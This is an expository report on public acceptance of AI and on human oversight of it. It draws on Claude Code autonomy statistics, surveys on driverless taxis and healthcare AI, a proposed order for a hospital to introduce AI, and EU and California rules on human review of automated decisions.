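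Researchers could test whether people's principles last by surveying the same people over several years. They would ask about AI therapists or AI childcare before such services reached an area, record what respondents expected to think later, and ask again once respondents or their neighbors had used the services. People in places without the services would provide a comparison. A law against AI therapy would prevent such a study where it applied, as well as the experience that might change people's minds. At least one trial on the subject, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was registered in May 2026 and is under way or planned, though some information about it is not public.

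## How acceptance changes with use, and how far surveys predict it

People who have never used an AI doctor or an AI driver may feel differently about it once they have. Usage records show what people do when they face a real choice, but they leave out everyone who never started or soon gave up.

### Letting a coding agent work alone

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software. It originally asked the user to approve each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had reached 750 sessions.

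Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Users who let the agent run instead of approving every action have more reason to interrupt, because they have to step in when it goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 percent of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Many experienced users therefore seem to have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it.

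These figures could arise without anyone coming to trust the agent more, because people who trust it less may be more likely to stop using it. Suppose 100 people try the agent, and 20 of them always use automatic approval while 80 never do. If all 20 stay and 50 of the others leave, automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 percent among those who remain. The study counted only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. Even the average user spends 20 hours a week with the agent, according to a later report from Anthropic.

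New users started with manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people discovering the alternative. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however much they trusted the agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That fits with people stepping in less when an agent does better, although staff may trust their own company's product more than other people do.

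People may also grant autonomy because little is at risk. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. But if irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have about a 55 percent chance of taking at least one.

Anthropic had its model, Claude, classify these actions because privacy rules kept staff from reading the records. If Claude wrongly labeled even 1 in 200 reversible actions as irreversible, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 0.8 percent. Claude could also have missed irreversible actions, or counted tests in which nothing real happened.

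Newer data suggest that people care more about some decisions than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to take a single action but rejected 39 percent of its proposed plans. They may want to control the overall plan without approving each step. But most single actions are routine, and people may approve them out of habit, so the 97 percent approval rate is a poor measure of trust.

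In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new sessions on most paid plans. In this mode, an automated check blocks risky actions instead of asking the user about each one. The change makes later usage figures harder to interpret, because people who never change the settings will count as users who let the agent act alone.

### Less acceptance after ChatGPT

The Swiss public became less accepting of AI in important decisions as AI became more familiar. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, compare surveys of 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two. Both surveys asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven decisions:

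- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing a job applicant to interview
- stopping a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Across the seven decisions, "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9 to 30.1 percent of answers, and "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1 to 10.5 percent. By a rough calculation, the average fell from 2.77 to 2.60 on a five-point scale. The decline was modest but statistically significant for at least four of the decisions. Differences between tasks persisted, with acceptance lowest for prisoner release, stopping therapy and hiring in both years.

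The surveys also asked who should make each decision.

| Preferred arrangement | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Support for AI acting alone was already so low that it could not fall much further. The main change was that more people wanted no AI at all, even with a human in charge.

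Baumann and colleagues suggest that news coverage of AI's errors and biases made people more skeptical. AI's share of Swiss news roughly tripled during the boom. Personal experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 55 percent of the 2023 respondents had never tried ChatGPT. People may also have pictured a different technology in 2023. Both surveys defined AI the same way, with examples such as Siri and facial recognition, but by 2023 many people probably thought of a chatbot that makes things up.

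The study can't show which of these causes mattered. It has no comparison country without the boom, and it treats the two surveys as separate samples, so it doesn't show how individuals' opinions changed. The decline was also uneven. University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, and men's only for loans.

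This result seems to conflict with the meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal*, which found that consumers' aversion to AI was close to zero in the most recent years. But consumers usually choose whether to use a product, whereas the Swiss surveys covered decisions that banks, employers and prisons make about people. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still not want one to decide whether they get a loan, so growing use of AI tools is weak evidence that people will accept AI decisions about themselves.

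### Using AI when others can see it

Records of use can also understate how willing people are to rely on AI. In Almog's experiment, remote workers chose a category for each blurred image, then saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time. An evaluator's rating affected which workers would be hired again.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when the evaluator could see only their accuracy, and in 26.2 percent when the evaluator could also see how often they had switched. Accuracy was also lower in the second group, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent, which is more than one extra mistake in 50 images. Almog assigned workers to the groups at random, so the difference comes from the evaluator seeing how often they switched, not from how much they trusted the AI.

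The workers used less AI even though they knew the evaluator was told to consider only their likely accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their strong work history didn't help. Their worry was reasonable. Almog later rehired some of them to rate other workers, with a bonus that depended on accuracy, and they penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

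Embarrassment can also affect surveys. Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people underreported their AI use in a university survey. An employer who finds little AI use in a staff questionnaire or in software logs may be measuring what employees think is safe to reveal.

### Wanting AI for other people

People can approve of an AI service without wanting it for themselves. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults about chatbots and robots that respond to people's feelings and needs. In four situations, an agent suggested a break from work, reported an elderly parent's fall, gave directions in a hospital or told a care team that a patient was distressed. Each situation had three versions, in which the agent was a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a robot that a person steered remotely.

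Participants assumed that the agent did at least as well as an average human. For each version, they rated whether they would seek out the service, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings for being glad it existed for others averaged 0.20 higher than ratings for seeking it out. The gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.23 across the 12 versions.

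Some of this gap has nothing to do with reluctance. Someone whose parents are young has no use for a fall alarm but can still be glad that others have one. People can also easily agree that a service should exist for those who want it, because agreeing commits them to nothing. The question about avoidance is a better measure of rejection. Avoidance averaged 0.44 among the quarter of participants who rated their own AI skills lowest and 0.24 among the quarter who rated theirs highest. Even in the group with the highest self-ratings, support for others' use was 0.17 higher than interest in using the service.

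The sample is too small and too familiar with chatbots to represent the country. But the same people answered every question, so differences between groups can't explain the gap. A company that asked people only whether they would be glad its product existed would probably overestimate how many customers it would get.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have several features that make people cautious about AI. They act alone in the physical world, and a serious crash can do irreversible harm. Many people now ride in them anyway, so they are a good test of how well surveys predict acceptance.

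Polls have long found that Americans fear self-driving cars. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reports that 78 percent were afraid to ride in one, according to the motoring organization AAA. InsideEVs reports that this had fallen to 61 percent in AAA's 2025 survey, but another 26 percent were unsure and only 13 percent would trust such a car. Trust had not risen since 2022, when 15 percent would have trusted one, according to Kelley Blue Book.

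The fear continued into 2026. In a February survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center, 71 percent said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43 percent who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

Meanwhile, Waymo's driverless taxi service has grown quickly. The company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in the three newest cities. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) counts 1.53 million driverless rides in California that September, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

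Driverless taxis can have record ridership despite widespread fear because ridership depends on a willing minority who live near them. Fewer than 400,000 customers could account for all of September's rides in California if each took four. A national survey gives equal weight to people who live hundreds of miles from the nearest driverless taxi.

Ridership also depends on what the company offers, so a dip that coincides with a service change isn't good evidence of lost public trust. In July and August, rides in California fell about 9 percent below June's level, around the time Waymo paused its freeway service, and they recovered as freeway access returned.

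### What riders see

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California from July to September 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. Hubbard notes that the rate counts any contact, however minor, and that it was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures. These figures don't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers, so we can't use them to judge whether people's fear is reasonable.

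Waymo passengers rarely see a collision. There was about one for every 20,000 rides, even counting collisions when the car was empty. In the forecasting experiments, people saw the model make errors repeatedly within minutes, and many stopped using it. Riders may stay partly because the failure they fear almost never happens in front of them. They are more likely to notice smaller problems, since Waymo's remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides.

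People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a similar gap. In its survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, 72 percent of riders and 21 percent of non-riders said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone.

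Batur and Pendyala say that nothing matters more than firsthand experience, but people who are already comfortable with self-driving cars are more likely to ride in one. About 7 percent of adults in this survey had ridden in a self-driving car, and comfortable riders made up about 5 percent of all adults. Since about 25 percent of all adults were comfortable, all of those riders could have felt that way before their first trip. Riders were also disproportionately male, young and highly educated, and these groups are generally more comfortable with the cars. Some people probably lose their fear after a smooth ride, but finding out how many would require an experiment that gave free rides to randomly chosen people.

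Even if riding caused the whole difference, it would have changed national opinion only slightly so far. A gain of 51 percentage points among 7 percent of adults raises the national average by less than 4 points. Surveys could therefore keep showing widespread fear for years even if nearly everyone who uses the cars is satisfied with them.

Having ridden in a self-driving car seems to make no difference to whether people want control. Three in four people wanted to be able to take over a self-driving car if something went wrong, and the same share wanted communities to have a say in how transportation uses AI. Riders were just as likely as non-riders to want both. Yet Waymo doesn't let its passengers drive, so many of these riders had presumably accepted a trip without the control they said they wanted. Wanting control therefore doesn't mean people will refuse to ride without it. The wish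 for control also seems to persist among experienced users of Claude Code, who stopped approving each action but kept interrupting it.

### Which answers predict behavior

Survey answers predict behavior best when they concern something the person could do themselves. Comfort with riding in a driverless car is closely linked to having ridden in one, though partly because the ride makes people more comfortable. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found stronger evidence that attitudes predict behavior. People who moralized AI more used it less, and the researchers measured the attitude before the behavior.

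General fear of a technology is a poor guide to how many people will use a service built on it. For a new robotaxi company, the 7 percent of Americans who would be very or extremely comfortable in a driverless car matter more at first than the 71 percent who would be uncomfortable. The 71 percent become important later, when the company has run out of willing customers.

Stated preferences between a human and an AI are also unreliable when people give up nothing by expressing them. In Himmelstein and Budescu's forecasting study, people's stated preferences had no effect on how much they used the advice. Statements about wanting control are unreliable in the same way. It would be more useful to ask what people would give up for their preference, such as whether they would wait longer or pay a higher fare for a taxi with a human driver.

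Survey answers about other people's use of AI, or about decisions by banks and hospitals, can't predict use in the same way. Patients rarely choose whether their hospital uses AI, so their disapproval may lead to complaints and appeals without changing whether the hospital uses it. Survey questions about using AI at work should also specify whether a manager will know.

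## In what order to introduce AI

The causes of acceptance suggest a procedure for deciding which tasks an organization, such as a hospital, should give to AI and when. The procedure combines findings from separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. Split the job into tasks. "Scheduling" covers both booking a routine check-up and deciding how soon to see someone with chest pain.
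2. Rate each task for the AI's ability, the need for personal treatment, the burden on staff, the stakes, reversibility and moral objection.
3. Give the AI the smallest role in which it would still be useful.
4. Write down what record of performance would justify a larger role.
5. Write down what would make the organization reduce the role again, and keep enough trained staff to do so.

Staff should rate which tasks are a burden, and patients should rate where they want personal treatment. To find moral objections, the hospital can ask patients whether they would accept the AI as it is, and then whether they would accept one that was better and cheaper than a person. The hospital should rate the AI's ability twice, once by testing it on the hospital's own cases and once by asking people how able they think it is. It should show people the test results if they underestimate a good system,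 and it shouldn't take advantage of their trust if they overestimate a bad one.

It makes sense to introduce AI first in tasks that workers find burdensome, but the burden doesn't justify leaving the AI unsupervised. Ghia and colleagues found that the more pointless a task felt, the less human involvement workers thought it needed, but they warn that such tasks can matter for compliance or accountability. Checking a patient's name against a wristband can feel pointless, but it catches the occasional mismatch.

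### Four tasks in one hospital

Suppose an American hospital is considering AI for scheduling, translation, reading scans and handling insurance claims. It runs its own insurance plan, so it decides some claims itself. The ratings are plausible guesses that a real hospital would replace with its own.

| | Scheduling | Translation | Reading scans | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability | High for routine bookings | High for common languages | High for some conditions | High for paperwork, uncertain for unusual cases |
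| Need for personal treatment | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Burden on staff | High | High | Mixed | High |
| Stakes | Usually low | Low to high | High | High |
| Reversibility | High | High if someone notices the error | Low for a missed cancer | Partial, through an appeal |
| Moral objection | Rare | Rare | Some | Common for refusals |
| AI's first role | Books routine appointments alone | Drafts written instructions for an interpreter to check | Gives a second opinion | Prepares the file for a person to decide |

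Scheduling comes first because the hospital can move a wrong appointment once someone notices it. The AI should refer anything that sounds urgent to staff, since a two-month delay could do serious harm.

Translation comes second, although Yam and colleagues found that Americans accept AI more readily for it than for any other healthcare task. A mistranslated dose can injure someone, and a patient who speaks no English may not notice the mistake. The hospital can start with written instructions, which are easier to check than speech. But if a patient arrives at night and no interpreter is available, the alternative may be gestures or a frightened relative, so the hospital could reasonably use AI for live conversation from the start.

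Reading scans comes third. The AI may be very good at it, but a missed cancer can be impossible to put right, and the hospital will take a long time to learn how often the AI misses one. Patients are likely to accept AI here if a doctor stays in charge. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which over half of Americans were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. Pew's question drew less support, probably in part because it didn't specify that a doctor could overrule the AI.

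Insurance claims come last because people object most to AI in this task and because patients have little power over the result. AI could still collect documents at an early stage and later approve simple claims alone, because a wrong approval costs the plan some money but doesn't leave a patient without treatment. A person should make every refusal and give the patient a reason.

The order is for expanding AI's role in each task. The hospital could try AI in a small advisory role in all four tasks at once, if it has enough staff to check the results.

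### How long a record has to be

A hospital that doesn't set its standard in advance may lower it later to save money, or expand the AI's role after a lucky month. The standard should include an error rate and enough cases to support it. If an AI makes no errors in n cases, the hospital can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below p when:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3 / p

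To show that the AI gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 bookings wrong, the hospital needs about 3,000 bookings without an error. At 400 bookings a day, that takes eight working days.

Building a track record takes much longer for scans. Suppose 1 in 200 scans shows a cancer, and the hospital wants evidence that the AI misses fewer than 1 in 50 cancers. The AI must catch 150 cancers in a row, which means reading about 30,000 scans. At 100 scans a day, that takes 300 days. If the AI misses one cancer, the requirement rises to about 237. A track record therefore takes longest to build where it matters most. Old scans with known outcomes can speed this up, though future patients' scans may differ from them.

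Someone also has to check the AI's work for errors. Staff may approve it out of habit, so independent checks of a random sample would be more reliable than counting approvals. The hospital should check its human staff's work in the same way, since the AI may do better than they do even if it falls short of the standard.

A rule for restoring human approval also needs numbers. If the AI makes 2,000 bookings a week and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, the hospital should expect two errors a week. A rule to restore human approval after six errors in one week would give a false alarm about once in 60 weeks. If the error rate tripled, the rule would have a slightly more than even chance of catching it each week. For scans, one unexplained serious miss should be enough to trigger a review. A new version of the AI should also have to pass the tests again before it takes over the old version's role.

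An organization can step back from AI only if people can still do the work. A hospital that dismisses its interpreters in the first month makes its decision to use AI hard to reverse, even if its contract with the supplier allows it.

### What raises acceptance

A good record may not persuade people by itself. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, so a person who received an intervention would be more favorable to the algorithm than a person who didn't about 56 percent of the time. Changing the setting in which people interact with the algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55, which raises that figure to about 65 percent.

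Qin and colleagues found an aversion of 0.50 where AI seemed less able or the task seemed personal. If the two scales are comparable, an average intervention might remove about half of that aversion. The advantage of changing the setting is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

Giving people control is one of the best-known ways to reduce aversion to algorithms, but not every kind of control helps. *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2024) repeated earlier tests of letting people adjust an algorithm's output and only partly confirmed the benefit. Letting people choose how the algorithm was trained also reduced aversion, but letting them change its inputs did not. Control over both the process and the output worked no better than control over either alone. A hospital probably gains little by adding more and more settings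 for doctors to adjust.

An AI can also keep some people's attention by giving advice less often. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. The AI gave one group no advice on two of the first six decisions, while the other group always received advice. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

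| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among less confident people could be due to chance, but the effect on the two groups differed significantly. Among confident participants, withholding advice some of the time seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than raised it. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later. Among those whose AI sometimes gave no advice, acceptance went from 61 to 67 percent.

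Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because confident people have to weigh each recommendation against their own opinion. That is plausible, and confident participants reported less effort with the quieter AI. However, the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point increase, which leaves most of it unexplained.

The finding could still matter for scans. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier field research in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI's input because weighing it took so much effort. An AI that commented on fewer scans might keep their attention. But the software would have to distinguish clearly between "no advice" and "nothing wrong", since a tired radiologist could mistake one for the other.

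### Informing people and manipulating them

Some ways of raising acceptance would work just as well for a bad AI. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest testing two promising ones: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. A true count of satisfied users is informative, but patients may be satisfied with a translation that contains an error they can't detect. Calling a claims decision "a simple calculation" when it depends on a doctor's judgment would be misleading.

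A hospital can check its methods by asking whether they would still work if patients knew what it was doing. Publishing the AI's error rate next to the radiologists' easily passes this test. Promising human review passes only if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree with the AI. In the abstention experiment, participants read that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, but the researchers withheld advice at random to isolate the effect of its absence. A hospital that told its doctors the same thing while withholding advice at random would be deceiving them.

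Pew Research Center found that at least eight in ten Americans want to know when AI analyzes scans, diagnoses conditions or explains lab results. Hiding the AI would avoid many objections, but it would go against this preference. Some people will object once they know. The hospital should treat their objections as a sign that its rating of the task was incomplete, and find out whether they concern performance or principle.

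### What developers build

A hospital can introduce AI in a sensible order only if the tools it needs exist, and developers may have neglected the tasks workers most want help with. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares American employment with 43 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to measure and improve AI agents. The tests concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of jobs. Management makes up only 1.4 percent of the test examples and legal work 0.3 percent, although people do most of this work on computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers favor tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check.

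This shows a mismatch with jobs, but not directly with what workers want. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 130 test tasks based on duties that workers in Shao and colleagues' survey had said they wanted to delegate. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against source material, whereas GDPval, an existing test that selects tasks by economic value, has an AI edit an article. When *JobBench* appeared in May 2026, leading models scored above 70 percent on GDPval, but the best result on the main *JobBench* tasks was 45.9 percent. Newer models would probably do better on both. The gap doesn't prove that developers had neglected what workers want, because the *JobBench* tasks are longer and the grading is stricter.

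Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 workers and 197 people who develop or work closely with AI systems to rate what an AI should be like when it helped with a given task. Workers wanted it to be straightforward, while developers wanted it to be polite. In the sectors where the groups clearly differed, the average gap was about 1.6 points on a five-point scale. The developers didn't choose any tasks, so the study isn't evidence that they choose the wrong ones, although people sometimes cite it that way. The finding that AI threatens enjoyable tasks comes from a separate index based on patents, which show what companies might build, not what they sell.

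Workers who build their own agents could avoid this mismatch. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examined agents that practitioners had shared on GitHub, a website for publishing software. The agents generally covered tasks that AI does well, but far fewer covered the work of the best-paid and most educated occupations. These professionals may have more freedom to keep doing their work themselves, or they may just not publish their tools, since a surgeon is less likely than a programmer to share an agent on GitHub.

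The evidence suggests that developers test AI unevenly and don't always ask users what they want. Ranjit and colleagues recommend giving workers a say in which groups of tasks an organization considers for automation, a decision that managers, suppliers and technical teams usually make. Before buying an AI system, a hospital could ask its radiologists whether they would prefer help with reading scans or with the paperwork that follows.

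### When acceptance and benefit conflict

Introducing AI first where people accept it can do harm, because acceptance doesn't show that an AI is safe or useful. In the German experiments on stakes, more students chose a less accurate human when the consequences were serious. A hospital that followed such preferences would delay a better system where it could prevent the most harm. It might also adopt a worse system for a task that nobody worries about.

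The following invented numbers illustrate how large both harms could be. Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's patients have a cancer visible on a scan each year. If radiologists miss 10 percent of these cancers and the AI misses 6 percent, each year the hospital delays using the AI means 40 more missed cancers. Suppose the hospital also translates 50,000 sets of instructions a year, and serious errors occur in 0.2 percent of the interpreters' translations and 0.5 percent of the AI's. Using the translation AI that patients like would cause 150 more serious errors a year.

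The translation case is easier to settle. Popularity can't justify a system that does more harm than the care patients would otherwise receive, unless they know about the difference and choose the system for another benefit, such as speed. Measured performance should therefore decide which tasks are open to AI, and acceptance should influence only the order in which AI is introduced and the role it plays.

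The scan case is harder, because people can have good reasons to refuse a more accurate system. *Just Because We Can, Doesn’t Mean We Should* argues that researchers too often treat refusal as bias, when it may rest on people's values. Competent adults can refuse medical treatment that would help them. People also have an interest in how others make decisions about them, and a lower error rate doesn't satisfy that interest.

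However, a majority in a survey can't give or withhold consent for everyone else. If AI reads scans more accurately than people do but 60 percent of patients dislike the idea, a hospital should let those patients decline it and still offer it to the other 40 percent. The hospital should respect an informed patient's refusal when the risk falls mainly on that patient and a person can read the scan instead. The case for overriding a refusal is stronger when the refusal endangers other people, for example when the scan could reveal a contagious disease. Unconscious patients should get whichever reading is more likely to be right, unless they have previously objected to it.

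Insurance claims should be handled differently, because the decision is imposed on patients who usually can't take their claim to another insurer. The hospital should accept some loss of speed or accuracy to have a person who must explain a refusal and can reverse it. But if human reviewers wrongly refused far more claims than the AI, keeping them in charge would harm the patients it is meant to protect. The hospital could then let the AI approve claims that a reviewer wanted to refuse.

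A hospital that introduces AI too fast can also lose the benefits it hoped for. Lindell reports in *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* that the share of Americans open to AI in their care fell from 52 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2026. In the same survey, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 62 percent used AI to understand their symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. People can evidently choose to use AI themselves and still resist their hospital's use of it.

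The risk of a backlash should be weighed like any other cost:

benefit of starting early > added chance of a backlash × benefit lost if one occurs

In the scan example, starting a year early prevents 40 missed cancers. If a backlash stopped the program for five years, 200 more cancers would be missed. Starting early is therefore worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a backlash by less than 20 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but doing the calculation helps keep a vague fear of bad publicity from outweighing a large and well-measured benefit. The hospital can also avoid much of the conflict by having the AI give a second opinion on every scan. If radiologists act on its correct warnings, patients get most of the benefit while a doctor still makes the decision.

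## What people expect of human oversight, and what it delivers

Most patients and developers want a person to keep some control over AI, but surveys rarely describe what that person would do. Answers to other questions suggest three expectations. People expect the person to understand the case, which is presumably why most of the students who used OpenClaw wanted to read the email before it went out. They also expect the person to be able to change the result, just as three in four Americans want to be able to take over a self-driving car. Finally, they expect the person to answer for the result, like the developer who said that approving code put their name on it. No single study has tested these three expectations together, so they are inferred from different groups.

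An approval step can lack all three. Suppose an insurer's AI recommends refusing 400 claims a day, and one doctor has to approve the refusals. The insurer can truthfully advertise that a doctor reviews every refusal. But in an eight-hour day, the doctor has 72 seconds for each claim, which is enough to read the AI's summary but not the patient's records. Approving a refusal takes one click, while overturning it requires a written explanation to a manager. If a patient complains, the insurer can say that a doctor made the decision, and the doctor can say that they followed the AI's recommendation.

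### What the laws require

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. *Rights of the data subject*, the chapter that contains Article 22, requires organizations relying on the contract or consent exception to let the person at least "obtain human intervention", express a point of view and contest the decision.

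The word "solely" could create a loophole, because a company might argue that a decision is partly human if one employee clicks "approve". The UK's version of the GDPR now addresses this in a section titled *Automated individual decision-making*, which counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU regulators' guidance also sets a standard for the human intervention that people can request. According to PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The insurer's doctor would have too little time to meet that standard.

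EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that a European Commission proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among member states seemed to drop this change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so the existing wording still applies.

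The EU AI Act's *Article 14* takes a different approach. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
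- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 therefore requires that oversight be possible, but it doesn't usually require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though a false match could do great harm in these areas.

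Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make older systems comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and a need for more guidance.

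California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on January 1, 2025, is narrower and stricter. A health insurer's AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can decide that care is not medically necessary, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. This comes closer to what people seem to expect, because someone who understands medicine must look at the individual case. However, the law sets no minimum time for this review, so an insurer could still give its doctors too many cases to read properly.

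### Whether reviewers catch errors

These laws can improve decisions only if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and based the errors on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

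| What participants had to judge | Share who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| A wrong figure with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A wrong figure from another year or category in the table | about 77% |
| A wrong figure that broke the task's rules | 31% |
| A correct figure that was hard to recognize as correct | 21% |

The reviewers were good at catching errors that only required comparing two numbers, but poor at catching errors that required understanding the rules. A computer could compare the numbers, so organizations are more likely to need a person for judgments that require understanding, where these reviewers did worst. They were not experts, though, and an accountant who worked with such tables every day would probably do better.

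Reviewers also rejected about a third of the correct figures, mostly because of the one difficult case. That share is a rough estimate based on their overall accuracy of about 67 percent.

Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the others, which supports the worry that extra work discourages people from correcting an AI. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not fall. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either. The bonus was small, but even a larger one wouldn't help much if people didn't know what to look for.

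Participants who were skeptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, because they missed fewer errors. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, and suspicion is useful when errors are that common. If an AI were right 98 percent of the time, the same suspicion might lead skeptics to overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones, so an employer could be wrong to conclude from this result that skeptics make better reviewers.

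In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 to test whether people and AI do better together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are worse than an AI at a task often struggle to tell when it is wrong.

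Those experiments used older systems, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, human involvement will reduce accuracy in more cases than it did then. But a current model can show the evidence for its answer, which could make its errors easier to find. People may also examine some kinds of output more critically than others. Claude Code users rejected the agent's plans far more often than its individual actions, perhaps because they are surer of what they want a program to do than of whether each command is right.

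Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and argued in 2022 that people can't do the job these policies give them. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, and that front-line staff may take the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

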